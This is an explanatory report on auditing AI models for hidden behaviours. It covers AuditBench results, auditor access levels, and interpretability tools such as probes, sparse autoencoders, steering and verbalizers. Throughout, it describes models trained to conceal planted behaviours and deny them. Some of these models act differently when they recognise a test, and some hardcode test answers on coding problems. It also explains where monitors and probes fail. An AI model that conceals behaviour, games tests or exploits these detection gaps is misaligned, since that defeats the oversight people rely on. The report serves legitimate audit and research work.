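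To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents describing an AI system that behaved that way. Many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them to stop confessing. The milder method used transcripts with the confessions edited out. The stronger method, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to do. Combining the two ways of planting with the two ways of concealing gave four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in total.

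An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the investigator. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the target model and write the target's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Twelve of the configurations each gave it one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten was right. The agent investigated each target 16 times per configuration, so each configuration's score comes from 896 runs.

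Seven of the tools needed no access to activations. With prefilling, the agent wrote the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue. User sampling made the model write the user's next message, and text completion made it continue a passage outside the chat format. Each of these three also had a scaffolded version, in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the answers at once. The seventh tool supplied summaries of 50 conversations generated by Petri, an automated auditing program.

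The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a type of verbalizer), and the logit lens, which turns an activation from a middle layer into the words the model would predict from it.

| Tools available to the agent | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
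| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of the same three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

White-box tools gave smaller gains, and only on some models. The five tools averaged 46.9 percent, against 40.2 percent for chat alone, on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. They made almost no difference on models that had the same concealment training but had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger concealment training, they averaged between three and four percentage points worse than chat alone.

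These averages include honesty steering, which adds a direction meant to make the model more honest. On the document-trained models with milder concealment, it scored about 11 points below chat alone, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged roughly 51 percent there. The activation oracle and steering based on prompts that draw out confessions did best. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

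A sparse autoencoder did help in one case. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With one of these models, an agent using chat alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. The autoencoder showed active features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it then found the behaviour in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two of the scaffolded black-box tools. These results may overstate how well all of these tools work, because this model was among the 12 that the researchers had used to tune them.

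The models that favoured Anthropic's staff gave the opposite result. No white-box tool helped, but scaffolded user sampling exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. In this method, the models write the user's side of a conversation, and they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

AuditBench does not quite support the conclusion that auditors should ignore activations, because three of its white-box tools gave the agent a fixed set of results from 50 general prompts. The agent could not choose a revealing prompt and look at the activations it produced, as a specialist normally would. Minder and colleagues (2025), whose work Sheshadri and colleagues cite, had an agent compare activations from before and after a model's additional training. The agent identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than methods that relied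 on prompting.

In other respects, AuditBench was probably easier than a real audit. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal representations, whereas a goal that emerged throughout training might be more diffuse. The agent was also allowed ten guesses, but a regulator given ten possible explanations of model B's refusals would still have to work out which was right.

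Difficulty varied with how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across all configurations, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. The hardest group had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points in that group. A good score on the easiest group would therefore be weak evidence that an auditor could cope with a model that hides its behaviour well.

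### Why good evidence did not always lead to the answer

Some tools produced output that pointed to the hidden behaviour but did not help the agent find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three causes.

The agent often barely used the tool. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where that was available. When it used prefilling, it tended to supply an opening the model would probably have written anyway, although prefilling is meant to push the model away from its usual answers. Scaffolding helped because the second model generated varied prompts, so the agent didn't have to think of them.

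Other tools drew the agent away from better lines of inquiry. After reading the Petri summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it used the questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries did help it find some behaviours, such as deferring to mistaken users, which it found in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But its success on models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37. Honesty steering was more damaging, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated the confessions. An auditor who presented such a confession to a court as the model's true state could do a lot of harm.

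The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from relevant evidence. One set of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another set grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

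These results bear on human auditors only indirectly, and the 35.5 percent is not an estimate of how a human would do. An experienced researcher might persist longer with an unfamiliar tool and be quicker to distrust a strange confession. But people tire of reading hundreds of completions, and they too can become attached to a vivid early theory. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. For now, an auditor's list of tools is poor evidence of competence, because a firm that owns a sparse autoencoder may be no better at finding hidden behaviour than one that only chats with the model.

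### Auditors who delegate work to AI agents

AuditBench is more directly relevant to audits in which agents do part of the analysis. Agents did so in the Hugging Face investigation, and Ryan Greenblatt found their work often incomplete, wrong or overconfident. Overconfidence is a particular problem for an auditor with thousands of summaries to review, because the auditor can't tell from a summary's tone whether it needs checking.

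ISA 620 concerns people and organisations, but its rules would suit agents fairly well. The auditor would test the agent before relying on it, check its conclusions against the source material, and remain responsible for the report.

Suppose an agent sorts 5,000 transcripts and marks 4,800 as containing nothing of interest. The auditor draws 150 of those at random and reads them. If three matter, the error rate in the sample is 2 percent, and the 4,800 probably contain about 96 such transcripts. If none matter, the true rate could still be as high as 2 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, so up to about 95 important transcripts might remain unread. The auditor should report the sample's size and results, and should separately check the 200 transcripts that the agent flagged.

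Whoever assesses an auditor's competence should also test the combination of people, tools and agents that will do the audit. An excellent researcher who hands most of the reading to a careless agent may produce a poor audit. If the auditor later switches to a different agent, the old score no longer reflects how the auditor works.

### A proficiency test

A test could follow AuditBench's general approach, but it would need clean models as well as models with planted behaviours. Every AuditBench target had a hidden behaviour and the agent knew this, so guessing carried no penalty and the benchmark cannot measure how often an investigator reports a problem in a clean model. An overseer needs to know that rate as well as how often an auditor misses a real problem.

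A body independent of both auditors and developers could prepare 40 models from the same base, planting a behaviour in 20 of them. It should give the clean models a similar amount of additional training on harmless material, so that auditors can't pick out the planted ones by looking for signs of recent training. For an audit like the bank's, some planted models would refuse unauthorised transfers only when they recognised a test, and their clean counterparts would refuse because the owner had not consented. The body would vary the training methods, because AuditBench's results depended heavily on them, and would not tell the auditors how many models were clean.

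An auditor could pass such a test by prompting alone, as AuditBench's best tools did. To test whether the auditor can read internals, the organisers could restrict part of the test to a fixed set of prompts on which planted and clean models give the same answers. The auditor could record and alter activations on those prompts but could not try other prompts.

The auditor would examine each model with the same staff, tools, agents and hours it uses in its paid work, then submit one answer, either a description of the hidden behaviour or "none found". Two scorers who don't know which auditor wrote the answers would compare them with the key, using rules fixed in advance for what counts as a match. An answer that names the wrong behaviour would count as a miss, because an overseer who acted on it would try to fix the wrong thing.

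The base model may also have oddities of its own, a complication that Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge in AuditBench. If an auditor reported a behaviour that nobody had planted, the organisers would try to reproduce it and, if it proved real, leave that model out of the score.

Suppose two auditors take the test with these invented results, and each answers "none found" for every planted model it misses.

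| | Auditor P | Auditor Q |
|---|---|---|
| Planted models identified, out of 20 | 12 | 18 |
| Planted models missed | 8 | 2 |
| **Miss rate** | **40%** | **10%** |
| Clean models correctly reported, out of 20 | 18 | 12 |
| False alarms on clean models | 2 | 8 |
| **False-alarm rate** | **10%** | **40%** |
| Correct answers overall | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Both auditors are right 75 percent of the time, but an overseer should use them differently. If each audited 200 commercial models, 10 of which had a hidden condition, then at these rates P would find 6 of the 10 and wrongly accuse 19 clean models, so about a quarter of its accusations would be correct. Q would find 9 and wrongly accuse 76, so only about one accusation in nine would be correct. But Q's clean reports would be more dependable, because about 0.9 percent of the models it cleared would have the condition, compared with 2.3 percent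 for P. A regulator about to approve a payments agent might reasonably prefer Q and pay for a second check of its accusations. A court considering a penalty should be slow to act on an accusation from Q alone.

Twenty planted models are too few to measure a miss rate precisely. Q missed two, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent, and P missed eight, which is consistent with a rate from about 19 to 64 percent. With ten misses in 100 planted models, Q's range would narrow to about 5 to 18 percent. A human team that needed several days per model could hardly complete a test that long, so the organisers might combine results from several smaller rounds.

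Each round would need new models. Sheshadri and colleagues have released theirs publicly, which makes them useful for practice but unsuitable for an exam. The published results should be separated by type of planted behaviour and concealment training, and should include the base model, the agents the auditor used, and the access the auditor had during the exam. An auditor who achieved a low miss rate by altering activations cannot be expected to match it on a commercial model if the developer offers only transcripts.

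## What access allows: probes, features and interventions

Auditors can have several levels of access between reading a model's transcripts and fully controlling it, and each level makes new methods possible. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors should have the deeper levels. At the time, calls for audits often did not specify the form of access. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had received little beyond black-box access. Casper and colleagues also quote Google's 2021 statement to the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

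### From outputs to training data

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can newly do |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Replies to chosen prompts | Run test sets; search for prompts that cause failures |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each possible next token | See how close the model came to a different answer |
| Activations | The numbers computed at each layer | Train probes and sparse autoencoders |
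| Weights and gradients | The whole model, with the ability to run and change it | Steer the model; search for failures efficiently; train it further |
| Training data and records | Data, code, documentation and internal test results | Trace a behaviour to its source; design better-aimed tests |

An auditor who sees only outputs has to guess which prompts matter, because there are too many to try them all. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also may not be able to tell which part of the product produced an output. If the bank's agent refuses an unauthorised transfer, the refusal could come from the model or from a separate filter. If it came from the filter, the bank could lose that protection when it replaced the filter.

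Token probabilities show how likely a model was to give the answer it gave. Suppose model B starts its refusal with 99 percent probability when the customer is Jane Doe and 62 percent when the customer has an ordinary name. Both transcripts contain a refusal, but the second was much less certain. An automated search could repeatedly change the prompt to lower the 62 percent further.

With activations, the auditor can look for the reason behind the difference. Such partial access, which Casper and colleagues call grey-box, varies widely. For example, a developer might supply activations from a single layer, on prompts it chose. The auditor could train a probe on those activations but not alter them.

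An auditor with access to the weights can alter activations while the model runs and compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change after a tiny change to each number inside the model. Gradients make the search for harmful prompts more efficient. The auditor can also train the model further to test whether it has a capability that ordinary prompts do not bring out. None of this requires the auditor to keep a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This would address much of a developer's concern about theft.

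A developer could grant access to training data and records without granting access to the weights, or the reverse. The bank's auditor might find thousands of practice refusals with placeholder names in the training data, which would give the auditor a specific suspicion to test. The data would also show whether the developer had trained the model on the auditor's test questions.

Experiments give mixed support to the view that more access makes audits better. In the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran, the only team that missed the hidden objective was limited to an ordinary API. But in AuditBench, prompting tools did better than tools that read activations.

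### How far data and compute can replace access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access helps an auditor compared with data and compute. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three resources: how much of the target model's internals each network received, how many queries it could learn from, and how many parameters it had (their measure of compute). Access started with the model's answer, then added the raw score or token probabilities, then the hidden layers from last to first. They ran each combination 64 times and looked for different combinations that performed equally well, which show where one resource can replace another.

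In the first task, on fairness, the network estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups. The targets were 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each, and the network saw between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Enlarging the network cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. With larger networks, more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because the gap is defined by the model's outputs. A regulator checking whether a lender's model approves men and women at different rates should ask for more queries before asking for activations.

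*Manipulation.* In the second task, a developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers and picked substitute inputs that reversed the prediction but left the model about equally confident. They scored the network by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen manipulated response above a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

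When the network had only the model's yes-or-no predictions, it stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains traces of the input that later layers have lost. With this extra access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger network rarely helped. The value of access also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In a trial where the substitutes did not match the original confidence, the raw score alone allowed near-perfect detection.

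The third task, detecting lies, used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and a hidden system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The auditing network saw the question and the reply, but not the system prompt. Average scores for the largest network were as follows.

| Model | Reply text, 3,000 transcripts | Text and token probabilities, 3,000 | One hidden layer added, 100 | One hidden layer added, 3,000 |
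|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

On Qwen, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer were far more useful than 3,000 without it. On Gemma the two were equally useful, and on Mistral the larger set of transcripts was more useful. A rule that set the same minimum access for every model would therefore require too much for some and too little for others. Layers further from the output each added 0.01 or less on average, and a network 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

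These good scores did not carry over to unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues tried the trained networks, unchanged, on three other kinds of deception: a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question, deliberately picking a wrong answer to such a question, and misdescribing its own character. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On deliberately wrong answers, the score fell to 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

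More access sometimes made the problem worse. On the deliberately wrong answers, scores were highest when the network had token probabilities and fell when it also had hidden layers. More data of the familiar kind did not help on average either. With full access, the average score on unfamiliar lies was 0.701 after 300 transcripts and 0.668 after 3,000, though it rose for some models and some kinds of lie. This is likely because the network had learned to detect an instruction to lie, which leaves traces in the activations, rather than lying itself. The wrong answers were also single letters, which may have contained too little information for the network to detect a lie.

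Two of the tasks used toy classifiers, and a better method might do more with the same resources. The networks also had only read access to the model's internals. They could not choose their next query based on the last answer or alter an activation, so the results do not measure how much being allowed to intervene would help.

### Linear probes

Four common tools for examining internals have a vocabulary that someone fixes before the audit starts. The simplest is the linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation *h* by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

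score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The auditor collects activations from prompts that have the property and prompts that lack it, then adjusts the probe's weights until its probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

Suppose each activation in the bank's model had three numbers, and training the probe on obvious tests and real requests produced weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. A request from Jane Doe gives the activation (1.5, 0.2, 0.8). Its score is 3 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 1 = 2.2, so the probe gives a 90 percent probability that the prompt is test-like. An ordinary request gives the activation (0.3, 0.9, 0.4), which has a score of −1.1 and a probability of 25 percent.

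Now suppose the model also recognises tests by the name of the payment software, a clue absent from the auditor's examples. Such a prompt might give (0.2, 1.4, 2.6). The third number is unusually high, but the score is only 0.4 − 1.4 + 1.3 − 1 = −0.7 and the probability 33 percent. The auditor would record no sign that the model had recognised the test, although it had.

An overseer can use a probe to show that a model's activations distinguish two sets of examples, but not that the model uses the difference or that the difference is the one named in the label. A probe trained to separate tests from real requests may have learned to detect length if all the tests in its training set were short and all the real requests were long. The choice of examples matters more than the simplicity of the probe. When Goyal and colleagues gave a linear probe and larger networks the same information about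 familiar lies, the linear probe did about as well as the best of the networks.

### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labelled examples. After the last layer, a model multiplies the activation by a matrix *U* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps to an activation *h* from an earlier layer:

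token probabilities = softmax(*U* × normalised *h*)

The output is a ranked list of tokens. For the prompt "New Orleans is in", "Louisiana" might first reach the top of the list two thirds of the way through the model's layers, which suggests that the model had determined its answer by then.

This can show an overseer that a model's middle layers favoured an answer the model didn't give. If "transfer" ranks highly in those layers before the bank's agent refuses, the auditor has a reason to look further. But like any list of concepts, it cannot show whether the model represented a transfer as a possible action or a rejected one. The method also assumes that earlier layers store information in the form the last layer uses. Where they don't, the list may be meaningless or, worse, plausible but wrong. Information that the model never turns into a next word may not appear.

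### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own vocabulary from a large collection of activations. It converts an activation *h* into a long list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from the list:

*f* = max(0, *Eh* + *c*)

rebuilt *h* = *Df* + *d*

Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *c* and *d* to minimise

(squared distance between *h* and rebuilt *h*) + α × (sum of the features)

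The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, with a weight α that the auditor sets. If α is too high, the SAE discards information, and if it is too low, each feature may mix several concepts.

Training produces features with numbers but no names. To label feature 4,017, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common. An overseer who hears that "the deception feature was active" is relying on a summary of those passages. The feature might respond to any story about crime, rather than deception specifically. The label may also miss weaker signals that the feature responds to, because it was based on the strongest examples.

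An SAE can suggest concepts the auditor had not thought to look for, which a probe cannot. It cannot show that the model lacks a concept, since the SAE's dictionary may have no feature for it. An accurately labelled feature can also have little effect on the model's behaviour. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, as it completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some features responded strongly to one particular name, yet after Munigety switched off fifteen of them together, the model still preferred the right name in 98 percent of the prompts.

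Those fifteen features accounted for only 31 percent of the variation in the activations, and the ones most specific to a name tended to have the least effect on the answer. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features often kept responding but had much less influence on the output. If a regulator required a developer to monitor such a feature, the monitor could keep detecting the feature after it had stopped tracking the behaviour. This is one researcher's result on a very small model, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

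### Steering

Probes, the logit lens and SAEs read activations. Steering changes them. The auditor usually finds a direction *v* by averaging the activations for texts that have a property, averaging those for texts that lack it, and subtracting. The auditor then adds a multiple of that direction while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + λ*v*

A positive λ strengthens the property and a negative λ weakens it. The bank's auditor would vary λ to check whether model B's refusal depends on recognising that it is being tested.

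This evidence depends on how well the direction isolates the intended concept. If only the test prompts had anonymous customers, the auditor may have removed anonymity along with test recognition, and could not tell which had mattered. Some concepts may not lie along a single direction, in which case steering can miss a real dependence. A large λ can also push the model into a state that no real prompt would produce. Steering results can be misleading, as with the false confessions it produced in AuditBench.

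### A bias audit with steering vectors

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turned steering into a complete audit procedure. They simulated decisions by courts, lenders, universities and doctors, using open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, some adapted to law, finance or medicine.

In the lending task, each model rated 1,000 applicants from a German credit dataset as good or bad risks. The black-box test described every applicant once as female and once as male and compared the ratings. For the white-box test, Cyberey and colleagues listed the applicant's gender as unknown and set it inside the model instead:

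new activation = old activation − its existing gender component + λ × gender direction

Removing the existing component puts all applicants at the same neutral starting point. The researchers then moved λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2 and fitted a straight line to the resulting ratings. The slope of the line measures the model's sensitivity to gender. A model passes if the slope is smaller than a threshold, which a regulator would have to set because the method does not supply one.

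A negative number in the table means the model was more inclined to rate men as bad risks. The figures are in percentage points, but the steering column contains slopes and the other two contain differences between groups, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Gender stated | Strongly gendered first names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
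| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

The ordinary black-box test missed most of the bias in Llama 3.1 and got its direction wrong in Fin-Llama3. To check whether the bias found by steering was real, Cyberey and colleagues removed the stated gender and inserted first names from American birth records. Names given almost exclusively to girls or to boys produced a gap of 4.26 points in Llama 3.1, close to the steering result. Real loan applications contain names, so this bias could affect applicants.

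The check also shows that a better black-box test would have found the problem, but the steering results gave the researchers a reason to design one. This partly reconciles the audit with Goyal and colleagues' finding that access adds little to fairness estimates. They measured a gap between groups the auditor had already defined, whereas steering can reveal that a model reacts to gender in forms the auditor has not yet tried.

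Steering also changed the influence of other facts, such as credit history, less than adding names did. Cyberey and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in ratings came from these facts, and the shares changed by at most 0.01 under steering and by up to 0.07 when they inserted names. In the university and medical tasks, both methods found little bias in most models, so the white-box test does not seem to indicate bias everywhere.

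The court results are less certain. The models decided whether to convict a defendant based on one remark, written in either African American or mainstream white English. For Saul-7B, a model adapted to law, the difference between dialects was 2.9 points, while steering towards the Black end of a race direction gave a sensitivity of 19.7. A second race direction, derived from different texts, gave only 4.6, which the researchers attribute to differences in layer and scaling. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often. An overseer could reasonably conclude that race affects this model's verdicts, but not that 19.7 is the size of the effect.

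### States a model cannot put into words

All four tools depend on someone having a word, a label or a set of examples for the state they are looking for. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic investigated which of its own states the company's model, Claude, could put into words (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

Their method, the Jacobian lens, is named after the table of derivatives that records how each output responds to a small change in each input. It measures how an activation affects the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", according to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). The logit lens, by comparison, identifies only the next token. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space.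 Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary is not an independent replication, because it grew out of several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, and the researchers revised the paper partly in response.

Anthropic describes the J-space as a set of representations the model can use in many ways. Once "France" is active there, the model can name its capital, currency or continent. But the model does most things without the J-space, including speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. When the researchers prevented Claude from using it, the model still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning.

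An auditing tool limited to what a model could say would therefore miss most of the model's processing. If Model B reasoned silently that a request looked like a test and so it should refuse, the Jacobian lens would have a good chance of showing this. But training might instead have linked placeholder names directly to refusal, making the response as automatic as choosing the right verb ending. The lens could then show nothing unusual even though the hidden condition remained, and asking the model about it would not help either.

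A probe can still detect such a state, because the auditor needs labelled examples of it, not the model's own account. The auditor could also repeat Anthropic's experiment by blocking the J-space and testing model B again. If model B still treated Jane Doe differently from a real customer, the condition would not depend on anything the model could report. An SAE may reproduce J-space patterns poorly. According to Anthropic, these patterns affect reasoning but are smaller in magnitude than other representations, and training an SAE to rebuild whole activations rewards accuracy on large patterns most.

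### What to ask the developer for

The auditor needs the exact checkpoint that customers will use, with its system prompt, its filters and any compression the developer applies before release. Compression alters the weights slightly, so a probe trained on the uncompressed model may not work on the compressed one.

The auditor also needs evidence that the audited model is the deployed one. The developer can compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and give it to the regulator before the audit. A matching hash later shows that the file is the same, but not that the company's servers are running it. To test that, the auditor can send unannounced prompts through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers, and if possible the token probabilities, with those from the audited copy. Hardware can cause small differences, so both sides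 should agree in advance on how much is acceptable. The manipulation experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests that answers alone are weak evidence, because a careful developer could substitute plausible ones. They also note that in the Hugging Face investigation, the outside researchers could not query the main model involved at all.

An auditor should have the right to build its own tools as well as use the developer's. That means being able to record and alter activations on prompts it chooses, and to train new probes on examples the developer has not seen. The choice of examples can't be left to the developer because probes have done poorly on unfamiliar lies. A probe that scores 0.99 on lies told under instruction may be useless for the lies that worry an overseer. If the auditor has to use the developer's SAE, the developer should disclose how accurately it reconstructs activations,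 and the auditor should relabel the important features using the passages that activate them.

Probes need little compute. Goyal and colleagues used 2.4 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to run about 20,000 transcripts through their four language models and collect the activations. Training and testing 71,680 auditing networks took another 458 GPU-hours, or about 23 seconds per network. A developer could hardly refuse a probe because of the compute it needs. Training an SAE takes much more computing time and many more activations, and for a commercial model all of it may have to happen on the developer's own machines. The auditor should therefore agree on the hardware and hours before starting, and plan for a wide variety of prompts, because thousands more of the same kind may add nothing.

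## Turning internal states into sentences

Probes produce scores, the logit lens produces lists of tokens, and sparse autoencoders produce numbered features. Someone then has to put these into words. A verbalizer is a model that describes an activation directly in words or answers questions about it. Its output is easy to read and search, but the auditor then relies on a second model, which can make its own mistakes.

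### Patching an activation into a prompt

The simplest methods need no training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues' Patchscopes and Chen and colleagues' SelfIE, both from 2024, take an activation from the model under study and insert it into a new prompt, such as "Tell me about X", in place of the numbers that represent "X". The model then continues as if X meant whatever the activation represents. If the activation came from the end of "New Orleans", the model might write about a city in Louisiana.

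A model asked to describe an inserted activation often writes something irrelevant, because the activation comes from a middle layer and the model has never processed one in place of an ordinary token. The description also depends on the size of the inserted activation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested SelfIE by inserting each activation at five strengths, up to 50 times its original size, and keeping the best description. An auditor who didn't already know the answer could not pick the best of the five.

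### Training a verbalizer to answer questions

Pan and colleagues' LatentQA trains the verbalizer on questions with known answers. For example, a user asks the target model for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, and the researchers record an activation from later in the conversation. The verbalizer sees only that activation and learns to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour. The researchers know the right answers because they have the original request. Karvonen and colleagues first train their activation oracles on a more general task, such as reproducing the tokens just before the activation, and then on questions like these.

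*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested all four methods on the same short texts. Each method received the activation of a text's last token and answered one question about the text's overall meaning and one about a detail. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Method | Trained to read activations? | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
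| Patchscopes | No | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| SelfIE | No | 0.120 | 0.044 |
| Activation oracle | Yes | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA | Yes | 0.475 | 0.516 |

Training helped enormously, but the trained verbalizers still scored only about half of the maximum on texts of 64 tokens or fewer.

Another weakness of question-answering verbalizers is that they can learn only from cases where researchers already know what the activation contains, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The bank's auditor could tell a model that it was taking a test, record its activations and use them as training examples. But the auditor can't label examples of a hidden condition that no one has found, and has to hope that the verbalizer's skill extends to it.

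### Whether a model is its own best reader

Li and colleagues at Transluce and MIT, in work that first appeared in November 2025, tested whether a model learns to explain its own computations better than another model does. They trained explainer models to answer three kinds of question about a target model: what sort of text activates a given sparse-autoencoder feature, how the target's output would change if one of its activations were replaced with one from a different prompt, and how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint such as "Hint: A" were removed. The reference answers came from automated labelling for the first kind of question and from experiments on the target for the other two.

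| Question (target model) | Trained copy of the target | Different model, also trained | Untrained copy of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| What activates this feature? (Llama 3.1 8B) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| What if this activation changed? (Qwen3 8B) | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| What if the hint were missing? (Qwen3 8B) | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The scores are out of 100. The first row shows how closely the descriptions matched the reference labels, and the other two show how often the explainer got the outcome exactly right. The trained copy scored highest in every row. With only 0.8 percent of the training data, it already reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores on feature descriptions.

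The advantage was larger when the explainers described whole activations, which they had not been trained on. Li and colleagues scored each description by how well it predicted where in a text the activation's direction would be active. The trained copy of the target scored about 50, and an untrained copy scored 43. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 34 at best, and Qwen3 scored 21. On this task, being the same model as the target therefore mattered more than the training did.

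However, "its own" is a loose description, because training makes the explainer differ from the target. An older relative, Llama 3 8B, also did about as well as the target's own copy, so the benefit probably comes from similarly arranged activations. The benefit may also shrink as training methods improve. Zhao and colleagues trained readers by showing them better and worse attempts at reading the same activation. A small Qwen3 model then scored 0.624 on Llama 3.1 8B's activations, slightly above the 0.608 of a Llama reader trained the same way.

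For now, an auditor who has the audited model's weights should normally build the verbalizer from that model. If the developer supplies only activations, the auditor can train a verbalizer from an open model, but a verbalizer for one model may do badly on another.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to describe activations without labelled answers. If a description captures what an activation contains, a second model should be able to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026.

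1. A frozen copy of the target model reads a large body of text. The researchers record activations from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and rescale each activation to the same length.
2. They make two more copies of the target. One becomes the verbalizer, which receives an activation in place of a token in a fixed prompt. The other becomes the reconstructor, which reads a description and outputs an activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one under study.
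3. In a warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and summarises the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write that summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
4. The summaries then drop out. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each new activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one.
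5. The researchers measure the squared distance between each rebuilt activation and the original, update both models to reduce it, and return to step 4 with new activations.

The two models need different kinds of training. The reconstructor outputs numbers, so ordinary regression can work out how to change each of its weights to bring those numbers closer to the original. The verbalizer outputs words, which it cannot adjust by a small amount, so it learns by reinforcement. Suppose it writes four descriptions of one activation and the reconstruction errors are 0.10, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.20. Training makes the first two descriptions more likely and the last two less likely. The reward for each description is

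reward = −log(reconstruction error) − β × drift

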